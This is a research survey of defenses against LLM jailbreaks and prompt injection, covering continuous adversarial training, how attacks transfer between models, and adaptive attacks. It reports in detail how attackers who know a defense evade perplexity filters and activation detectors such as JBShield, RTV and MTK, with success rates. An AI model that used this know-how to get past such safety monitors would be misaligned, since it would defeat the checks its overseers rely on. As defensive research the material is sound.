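In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar comparison to text. Their guard, built on a diffusion language model, scores how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a prompt and uses the difference to judge the prompt. They report fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that contain unsafe-looking cues.

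How well a guard model separates harmful requests from harmless ones depends on its training examples of both. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, the guard caught 98 percent of the implied requests that Gemma answered, up from 24 percent. But it also began flagging 16 percent of harmless requests with indirect wording, because all the indirect text in its training data was harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings cut those false alarms to 1.1 percent, and the guard still caught 89 percent of the harmful ones.

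## Can training on internal perturbations replace training on text attacks?

A developer can rely on an internal defense alone only if a model that withstands changes to its internal representations also withstands changes to its input text. In Hu and colleagues' tests, training on embedding changes stopped the scrambled prompts of best-of-N but barely helped against fluent prompts from a diffusion model. The question matters in practice because internal perturbations take far less computation to find than text attacks.

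### Continuous adversarial training

R2D2, the adversarial training method used as a baseline for circuit breakers and ReFAT, searches for new GCG suffixes while the model trains. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with small changes to the token embeddings. They wanted to know whether the resulting robustness would extend to text attacks.

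Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alternates between attacking the model and updating its weights. Write E(x) for the embeddings of a harmful request x. The attack adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token i and looks for the changes that maximize

log P(harmful answer | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token.

The radius ε limits how far each embedding can move. The update then holds δ fixed and minimizes a loss, later used in MixAT, that makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The update also trains the model on ordinary conversations.

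Finding δ takes ten gradient steps, so CAT needs much less compute than a search over tokens. With Mistral-7B on one GPU, a single weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the perturbation radius ε to between 5 and 10 percent of the average length of a token embedding. If all embeddings have length 1 and two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5, swapping one token for the other moves the embedding by 1, which is ten to twenty times ε. Almost none of the perturbed requests in training match any other text, so if CAT protects against text attacks, the model must have learned something that also works for changes much larger than ε.

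In the 2024 tests, training on internal perturbations could often replace training on text attacks. CAT made all five models more robust on average against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 40 HarmBench requests. PAIR succeeded on 10 percent of requests to Zephyr-7B after CAT and 40 percent after R2D2, but it still worked well on Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini after CAT. A variant called CAPO, which uses a preference loss and needs no ordinary conversations as training data, stopped every attack on Phi-3-Mini in the main test. Gemma gained no robustness when Xhonneux and colleagues trained it with CAPO but left out the perturbations, so the perturbations were responsible for CAPO's gains.

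They also found that models with a low loss under embedding attacks had a low loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. This is limited evidence, because their reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models.

Most HarmBench requests are commands, and models trained on them learned to refuse commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to phrasing in their own models, though those models refused far fewer harmless commands.

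### Retraining CAT in 2026

CAT looks weaker against GCG in newer tests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained four models with the public code and compared CAT with two versions of their own method. The numbers are GCG success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | CAT | CAT, learned weighting | CAT, optimized weighting |
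|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 77.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.5 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 |

CAT made no difference on Llama-2. On Llama-3, GCG succeeded on nine of 40 requests after CAT, up from four before. Plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and AutoDAN succeeded at most 5 percent of the time on each of the four models trained with CAT.

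The last two columns change only how training combines the losses. CAT takes a plain average over the examples in a batch. Zhang and colleagues use

T · log(average of exp(loss / T)),

which gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, the hardest one gets 91 percent of the weight at T = 1 and 40 percent at T = 10. Training either learns T or recalculates the best value at each step.

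This lowered GCG's success rate on every model, even though the embedding attack was unchanged. Some of CAT's weakness therefore comes from how it uses the perturbed examples rather than from a gap between embeddings and text. However, Llama-3, where the success rate fell to zero, answered only 65 percent of 40 very simple harmless requests, compared with 100 percent after ordinary CAT.

### A proof for a simplified transformer

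*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) partly explains why training on tiny embedding changes can protect against text attacks. To make a proof possible, it studies a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax function that real models apply to attention scores. This transformer solves regression problems and produces no text.

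Each prompt contains N example points x₁ to x_N with their answers yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a query point without an answer. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples. An embedding matrix W converts each point before it enters the attention layer. During training, an adversary shifts the embeddings of all the examples by up to ε each. At test time, an attacker shifts the last M example points themselves by up to ρ each, to simulate a suffix attack.

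Fu and Wang prove that the average squared error under this attack is at most a constant plus another constant times

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained matrix W, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If there are two singular values, both equal to 1, and Mρ²/N² is also 1, the expression is 4 without adversarial training, 2 at ε = 1 and 0.24 at ε = 2. A larger radius in the embedding space thus gives a better guarantee against attacks on the input. CAT depends on this relationship.

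The guarantee improves little while ε is small compared with σ_min. In the example, ε = 0.1 lowers the expression only from 4 to 3.9996. It also improves for a reason that developers would not welcome. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional data of variance 1, W = 1 and very many examples, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction becomes

prediction = correct answer / (1 + ε²).

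At ε = 3, the model predicts a tenth of the correct answer whatever the examples are. Attacks on the examples therefore do little harm, just as jailbreaks don't work on a chatbot that refuses every request.

Several assumptions separate this result from real language models. The data follow a normal distribution, the weights start from a special form, and training minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss because the true loss is too hard to analyze. The attacker makes bounded, continuous shifts, whereas a person attacking a chatbot swaps whole tokens. The attacker also does not change the query, so the theorem does not cover rewording the harmful request. Fu and Wang also assume that embeddings have no more dimensions than the input. This can be realistic, because a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can be treated as an input with 128,000 dimensions, many more than an embedding has.

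They also ran CAT on six real models. Win rate is the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The other columns show attack success rates.

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | Win rate, before | Win rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 64.4 | 7.8 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
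| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 41.8 | 5.0 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 46.2 | 15.2 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

CAT lowered the success rates of both GCG and PAIR on every model, though PAIR's fluent rewordings still succeeded on more than half of requests to CAT models in the MixAT tests. Vicuna and Mistral, the two models that gained most against GCG, also lost the most usefulness, so some of their robustness probably comes from answering less well in general.

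The theorem suggests that an embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. With the penalty, Vicuna's win rate was 65.1 percent, though slightly more attacks succeeded, while Llama-3.1's win rate was only 29.7 percent. This is a weak test of the theory because the new method also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, which could by itself make a model more useful. Varying the strength of the penalty also had no consistent effect.

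### A comparison with training on text

The evidence least favorable to training on continuous perturbations comes from prompt injection. Chen and colleagues tried this method on Llama-3.1-8B before choosing text attacks for SecPO. They added ten trainable embeddings to each written injection and adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model obey it. They then used DPO to train the model to ignore these modified injections.

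The table compares this with DPO on fixed, written injections. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics, and all results are percentages.

| Training | Position of the embeddings | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 |
| Written injections | – | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Continuous | Scattered through the injection | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
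| Continuous | Scattered through the injection | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| Continuous | Between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| Continuous | Between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
| Continuous | End of the injection | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
| Continuous | End of the injection | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

All six continuous versions were less secure than the model trained on plain text. Ten steps always gave better security than five, but lower scores on both tests. The model lost nearly half its MMLU-Pro score when the embeddings were placed between sentences.

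The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table because it used only fixed attack templates. Meta-SecAlign, the model trained on written injections, scored best here, but adaptive attacks later broke it in most cases. A low attack success rate on the templates therefore predicts little about security, and Chen and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the continuous versions. Training against a stronger adversary might have helped against adaptive attacks, but testing with fixed templates would not show this.

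The continuous experiment used ordinary DPO, which may also have been a poor choice of loss. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that DPO-style training became unstable when the undefended reference model received the perturbation, so CAPO gives that model the clean request, as SecPO's own loss does.

That evidence also comes from only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and one kind of attack, prompt injection. Resisting jailbreaks is a different task, because the model has to recognize harm rather than work out whose instructions to follow. There, experiments with CAT show that training on embedding perturbations does make models more robust to text attacks.

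### Same behavior, different coordinates

Internal perturbations and text attacks also differ in how well they transfer to other models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input in different coordinates.

Let the first network compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of x and w is a vector of output weights. The second network has representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every x, and any change to x affects their outputs equally.

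Adding the same vector δ to both representations changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes usually differ.

Suppose w = (1, 2) and a text has φ(x) = (2, 1), so that f(x) = 2 + 2 = 4. Let Q rotate vectors 90° clockwise. The second network then has representation (1, −2) and weights (2, −1), so its output is also 2 + 2 = 4. If an attacker rewrites the text so that the first representation becomes (4, 3), the second becomes (3, −4), and both outputs rise to 10.

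An attacker who can change the first network's representation directly would push along w, since that raises the output fastest. Adding δ = (1, 2) raises the output by 5, from 4 to 9. The same δ has no effect on the second network's output, which changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. If Q were a half turn, δ would lower the second network's output by 5.

In general, the share of the effect that survives is cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in many dimensions, cos θ is nearly always close to zero. In 4,096 dimensions, an attack keeps about 1.2 percent of its strength on average, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction. The chance that it keeps even a tenth of its strength is less than three in a billion.

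Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they tested the idea on trained models. They sorted eight language models into three groups, where all the models in a group had the same number of embedding dimensions. For each model they optimized a soft prompt, a block of 80 embeddings that match no words and go before a harmful request. They then tried the same block on the other models in the group. Many soft prompts jailbroke the model they came from, but almost none had much effect on the others.

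The optimization gave very different results from one random start to the next, which limits what this experiment can establish. Gupta and colleagues also did not run a text attack on the same eight models. Instead, they compare their results with the original GCG experiments, in which suffixes found on open models also worked on some commercial chatbots. Transfer was unreliable in their own text-only test of GCG on 16 vision-language models, where suffixes optimized on one pair of models succeeded anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time on the others.

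Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets, giving 13 versions, counting the original. Soft prompts found on one version usually worked on the others. The versions' activations for the same text had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second measure, CKA, supports the rotation argument. It compares how two models arrange a set of texts relative to one another, ignoring rotation. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99, so they arranged the texts in almost the same pattern but in different coordinates.

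### Models that share text jailbreaks

Even if coordinates do not matter for text attacks, the pattern of the activations might. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, collecting ten answers from each model to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts.

To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in each model's activations. The models' similarity is the number of neighbor pairs that appear in both models divided by the number that appear in at least one. Like CKA, this measure ignores rotation. The two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof would have a similarity of 1, and every text attack on one works on the other, but hardly any internal attack does.

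In every pair of models with very similar activations, a jailbreak that worked strongly on one was a good predictor of success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so similar activations seem to be sufficient for sharing jailbreaks but not necessary. Similarity and shared jailbreaks were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model, the student, to imitate another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included the student's own refusals in the training data to keep it safe. In one case this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 (from about 44 shared neighbors in every 100 to about 59). Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, including GCG suffixes optimized on the student. This happened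 with all three pairs of models they tried. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, although imitation changes the student's style of answering as well as its activations.

### What developers can reuse

Gupta and colleagues tested attacks, but the same reasoning applies to defenses. A refusal direction or a linear probe is a list of numbers in one model's coordinates. Even if every jailbreak of that model moves its activations the same way, the direction may not mean anything in an independently trained model, so a developer has to compute it again. This is easy for a refusal direction, which needs no training, but the developer has to repeat all of the CAT or circuit breaker training for each new model that needs it.

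Fine-tuned versions of one base model may be an exception. If soft prompts carry over between them, a probe or direction might too, at least when fine-tuning is light. Training can also change the direction within a single model, which is why ReFAT keeps recalculating it.

Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility of using the mismatch for defense by scrambling a model's weights without changing its behavior. This would disable an internal attack copied from another model, but someone with the scrambled weights could run the optimization again to find a new attack.

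Text filters avoid this problem because they do not use the coordinates of the model they protect. Angell and colleagues favor such external safeguards but did not test one, and an attacker might be able to imitate a filter as well.

Text attacks can also be reused as training data. Chen and colleagues optimized injections against Llama-3.1-8B, which took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, including the training. They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on the saved injections, without searching for new ones, in 7 hours on 8 GPUs. The genetic search succeeded about as rarely on Qwen as on Llama, so the injections worked about as well for training a model from a different family. Reuse worked less well when ordinary DPO replaced SecPO's loss. The same attack then succeeded 60.9 percent of the time on Qwen, about twice its rate on Llama.

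A developer using CAT cannot save perturbations for another model this way, but has less reason to, since each takes only ten steps to compute.

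## What an attacker who knows the defense can still do

How well a defense works depends on how much the attacker knows about it and what they can change. A customer of a chat service can change only the request, while someone who has downloaded the model's weights can change any step of the computation.

### What each attacker can reach

A customer's text has to get past every defense the company has set up, which may include an input filter, the model's safety training, a probe on its activations and a check on its answer.

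Images give an attacker more freedom than text, because pixels can be adjusted in tiny steps while tokens have to be swapped whole. A perplexity filter also can't score an image. Defenses inside the model still apply, because the model turns images into activations too. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an activation detector on fixed jailbreaks that use images. The detector's AUROC was 0.94 on one vision-language model and 0.92 on another, about the same as on text.

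Someone running downloaded weights can leave out the filter and any activation monitor, edit the activations directly, or train the model further. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) notes that models run locally lack the moderation that providers add to their services.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can change | Defenses the attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words of the request | Input filters, safety training, activation monitors, output checks |
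| Text and images | Words and pixels | The same, but perplexity filters cannot score the image |
| Weights | Text, embeddings, activations and the weights themselves | Only what training has built into the weights |

Many published tests assume that the attacker has a copy of the weights and full details of the defense, uses them to search for a prompt, and then sends that prompt to a guarded system. This could happen to a company that runs an open model behind its own detector. For a company that keeps its weights secret, it is a worst case.

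### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

In a fixed test, researchers collect jailbreaks that worked on an undefended model and count how many still work once the defense is in place. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes non-adaptive attackers, who keep any prompt that gets a harmful answer from the model, from adaptive attackers, who also query the monitor or a stand-in for it and are rewarded for evading the monitor. Luo and Han's pipeline tests used non-adaptive attackers.

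The success rate in a fixed test is only a lower limit on how often an attacker who knows the defense can succeed. If old jailbreaks succeed 2 percent of the time and a new attack succeeds 60 percent of the time, such an attacker can succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

Fixed tests can also rank defenses in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to treat a manipulated prompt like the clean original. One trains the model's output to match, and the other trains its activations to match. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed prompt injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4 percent of the time after output training and 29.6 percent after activation training. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended version.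 These attackers' injections succeeded 57.4 percent of the time after output training and 37.0 percent after activation training.

Attacks adapted to a defense often succeed far more than fixed tests suggest. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that three defenses with low attack success rates in fixed tests had rates of up to 50 percent under adaptive attack. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate over all cases would probably be lower.

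An adaptive test has to give the attacker knowledge of the defense, a goal that includes evading it, and enough computing time. An attack should count as successful only if the answer is harmful and the defense fails to stop it. Nasr and colleagues also want human attackers in such tests. They broke 12 well-known defenses, fully or substantially, using a mix of people and algorithms. They think language model defenses are tested less well now than image classifiers and similar systems were ten years ago.

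Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, propose as a sanity check that an attacker who can change the embeddings without limit should always succeed, so a low success rate suggests that the attack was weak. When they improved the embedding attack on the two circuit-breaker models and sampled 20 answers per request, its success rate rose to 100 percent on both models, from 15.7 percent on one and 9.6 percent on the other.

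### The Purple Problem

A defense can fail because its designers defined harm badly or because it enforces a good definition unreliably. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) isolates enforcement by defining an unsafe answer as any that contains the word "purple", a definition nobody could dispute.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid the word, using questions such as what color you get by mixing red and blue. All three models avoided it every time on new questions of this kind. The researchers then added further defenses and attacked each one, first with GCG suffixes found earlier and then with an attack that took the defense into account. The numbers are attack success rates in percent.

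| Added defense | Fixed suffixes, all models | Adaptive, Llama-IT | Adaptive, Vicuna | Adaptive, Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| Paraphrasing | at most 0.4 | 89.8 | 62.5 | 82.1 |
| Adversarial training on suffixes | 0 | 91.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

All three defenses stopped nearly all attacks that used fixed suffixes, but failed most of the time against an attacker who knew the defense. Adversarial training changes the weights and the other two act on the text, so both kinds of defense were vulnerable. Training did lengthen the attacker's search, which on Llama-IT took 100 steps on the original model, 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after adversarial training.

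The filter in this test scored whole prompts, so the result does not cover the windowed filter that Jain and colleagues recommended. Avoiding one common word is also an odd task for a chat model, and how well a model resists attacks on that task may not predict how well it resists harmful requests. An output check that searches for "purple" would have stopped every attack, but no such exact check exists for harm.

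A fluent jailbreak can get past a perplexity filter even if the attacker doesn't know the filter is there. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 readable jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. None of the prompts had been adapted to a defense, and the perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials.

### Detectors that read activations

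An attacker who knows how an internal detector works can also evade it. JBShield checks the activations for two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking. Its developers reported that an adaptive version of GCG never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built an adaptive attack that succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average across five settings and 53.4 percent in the strongest. These rates count only requests for which the search found a candidate suffix. In the strongest setting it found one for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100.

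JBShield also has a version that alters the activations of a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. The attack succeeded against that version up to 30.7 percent of the time. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples did not consistently lower the attack's success rate, which ranged from 43.6 to 64.1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in four other detectors. They set each one to flag about 5 percent of harmless prompts and designed an attack for each. They then computed

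joint success = jailbreak rate × (1 − detection rate),

which estimates how often an attack both gets a harmful answer and goes undetected. The average was 60 percent on Llama-2-7B and 88 percent on Vicuna-7B. On Vicuna, none of the four detectors caught any of the adaptive attacks.

### The rebuilt detectors

Both groups then built detectors that follow a prompt through several layers. Derya and Sunar's method, representation trajectory verification (RTV), measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers per prompt. The score is

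min(distance to the harmless profile, distance to the harmful profile),

where each profile comes from 100 example prompts and the distance is the Mahalanobis distance. A plain harmful request matches the harmful profile and gets a low score, which is acceptable because the model refuses such requests by itself. Jain and colleagues set their perplexity filter on the same reasoning. The median score was 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts, and 7.1 for the attacks that had beaten JBShield.

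RTV caught all 164 of those attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts. Derya and Sunar then designed two attacks against RTV, giving the attacker full knowledge of it. The better one succeeded on 7 percent of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

RTV's results on older attacks bear on whether unusual text produces unusual activations. RTV caught every prompt encoded in base64 or translated into Zulu, and 88 percent of GCG suffixes, but only 58 percent of PAIR's fluent rewordings. Its harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, so the test did not measure whether RTV would also flag a harmless question in Zulu.

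The 7 percent figure is not a worst case. RTV already misses 42 percent of PAIR's prompts when the attacker knows nothing about it, although a missed prompt does damage only if the model also answers it. RTV's designers ran the adaptive tests themselves, on one model and one family of suffix attacks. JBShield's developers had also run adaptive tests on their own defense and reported zero.

Zhang and colleagues' detector, manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), compares a prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to the prompt's and records the ranks of the nearest harmless examples. For a recipe request, the nearest harmless example might rank first at every layer. For a jailbreak, 30 harmful examples might be closer in a middle layer, so the nearest harmless one ranks 31st. It might then move up to second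 near the end. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags rank sequences like the jailbreak's.

| Model | Jailbreak rate | Detection rate | Joint success with MTK | Average joint success, four earlier detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 76% | 17% | 60% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 85% | 13% | 88% |

The improvement is large, but the joint rate is exact only if MTK catches successful and failed attacks equally often. If every attack it missed on Llama-2 had succeeded, the joint rate would be 24 percent. The attacks also targeted substitutes for MTK's score, because rankings give an attacker no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack may exist.

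False alarms limit how an operator could use MTK. It caught 93 percent of fixed GCG attacks when it flagged 5 percent of harmless prompts, 74 percent when it flagged 1 percent, and 19 percent when it flagged 0.1 percent. By comparison, Anthropic's system flags about 0.05 percent of real traffic.

A detector can also read activations while the model writes its answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that such a detector completely stopped two kinds of adaptive attack on a Llama model, but a search aimed at the detector still succeeded 30 percent of the time. On Mistral, the version built for prefilled answers detected none of the adaptive attacks.

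### Defenses trained into the weights

An attacker who holds the weights can switch all these detectors off but cannot skip a defense built into the weights. In activation consistency training, the loss is

Σ ‖h(disguised request) − h₀(plain request)‖²,

where h₀ is the original model's activation and h that of the model in training. The sum runs over all layers and the few template tokens that follow both requests. The model thus learns to represent a disguised request as it represented the plain one, which it usually refuses.

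Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models this way, with about 100 pairs of requests each. An attacker model trained against the undefended versions succeeded nearly every time. When they trained it against the defended versions, its success rate fell close to zero on three of the five. Training the outputs instead was much less reliable. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test dropped by a few points. The method worked less well against prompt injection, where neither kind of training protected Gemma-4-E4B from an adaptive attacker.

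These attackers could send only text. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) tested a related method against both text and embedding attacks. The method trains the model to represent a harmful instruction the way it represents a similar one that it handles safely, while part of the network searches for representations that still get past the defense. The attacker optimized every attack against the defended model. The table gives success rates in percent.

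| Attack | Original model | Circuit breakers | Latent instruction alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search (PEZ), Gemma-2-9B | 57.1 | 22.2 | 1.5 |
| Restricted embedding attack, Gemma-2-9B | 95.3 | 93.7 | 49.2 |
| Restricted embedding attack, Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8 | 65.6 | 28.1 |

The restriction on the embedding attack was mild, but Easley and Farquhar write that without it, such attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". They also say that their method does not stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterward.

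No defense tested here holds against an attacker with full control of the embeddings, but internal defenses can still help against text attacks. On Gemma, half of the restricted embedding attacks succeeded against the same trained model that stopped almost all of the text attacks. This gap is consistent with the proof by Mishra and colleagues that steered activations almost surely match no prompt. The proof does not cover quantized models, which round their numbers to save memory and could in principle map different states to the same values, but the pattern held in an experiment on a 4-bit model.

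### Evading a text filter and an internal detector at once

Adding a second defense can never make an attack easier, but it may not make it any harder. Suppose that 90 of 100 requests have a working jailbreak that passes a text filter, and 20 have one that passes an internal detector. The number with a single jailbreak that passes both could be anything from 0 to 20. If it were close to 20, adding the filter to the detector would protect against almost no additional requests.

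Researchers have measured the trade-off for a detector used alone. Zhang and colleagues varied how much weight their attacks on MTK gave to evasion. In one version, raising the weight from lowest to highest cut detection from 80 to 29 percent, but also cut the jailbreak rate from 62 to 21 percent. The share of attacks that both evaded detection and jailbroke the model rose only from 12 to 15 percent. In another version, the jailbreak rate fell to zero at most settings. Derya and Sunar's attacks on RTV got the model to comply about 95 percent of the time but seldom evaded the detector as well. They attribute this to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking like a harmless request.

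Attackers did not face this drop in success with the older detectors. On Vicuna, attacks designed to evade them still jailbroke the model 81 to 92 percent of the time. Whether evading a detector makes an attack less successful therefore depends on what the detector measures.

Neither group put a perplexity filter in front of the detector in its main experiments. Their attacks append optimized suffixes, which such a filter often catches, so adding one might lower success rates further. But fluent text could get past both the filter and the detector. PAIR's prompts pass a perplexity filter easily, and RTV misses many of them. MTK separates PAIR's prompts from harmless ones much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on four models, but its adaptive tests did not include a fluent attack.

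The closest measurement of a combined defense is Anthropic's test of a probe used with a text classifier. Paid testers could adjust their prompts as they went, and they found only one serious vulnerability. However, they had no access to the weights, and the classifier scores text by its meaning rather than its perplexity.
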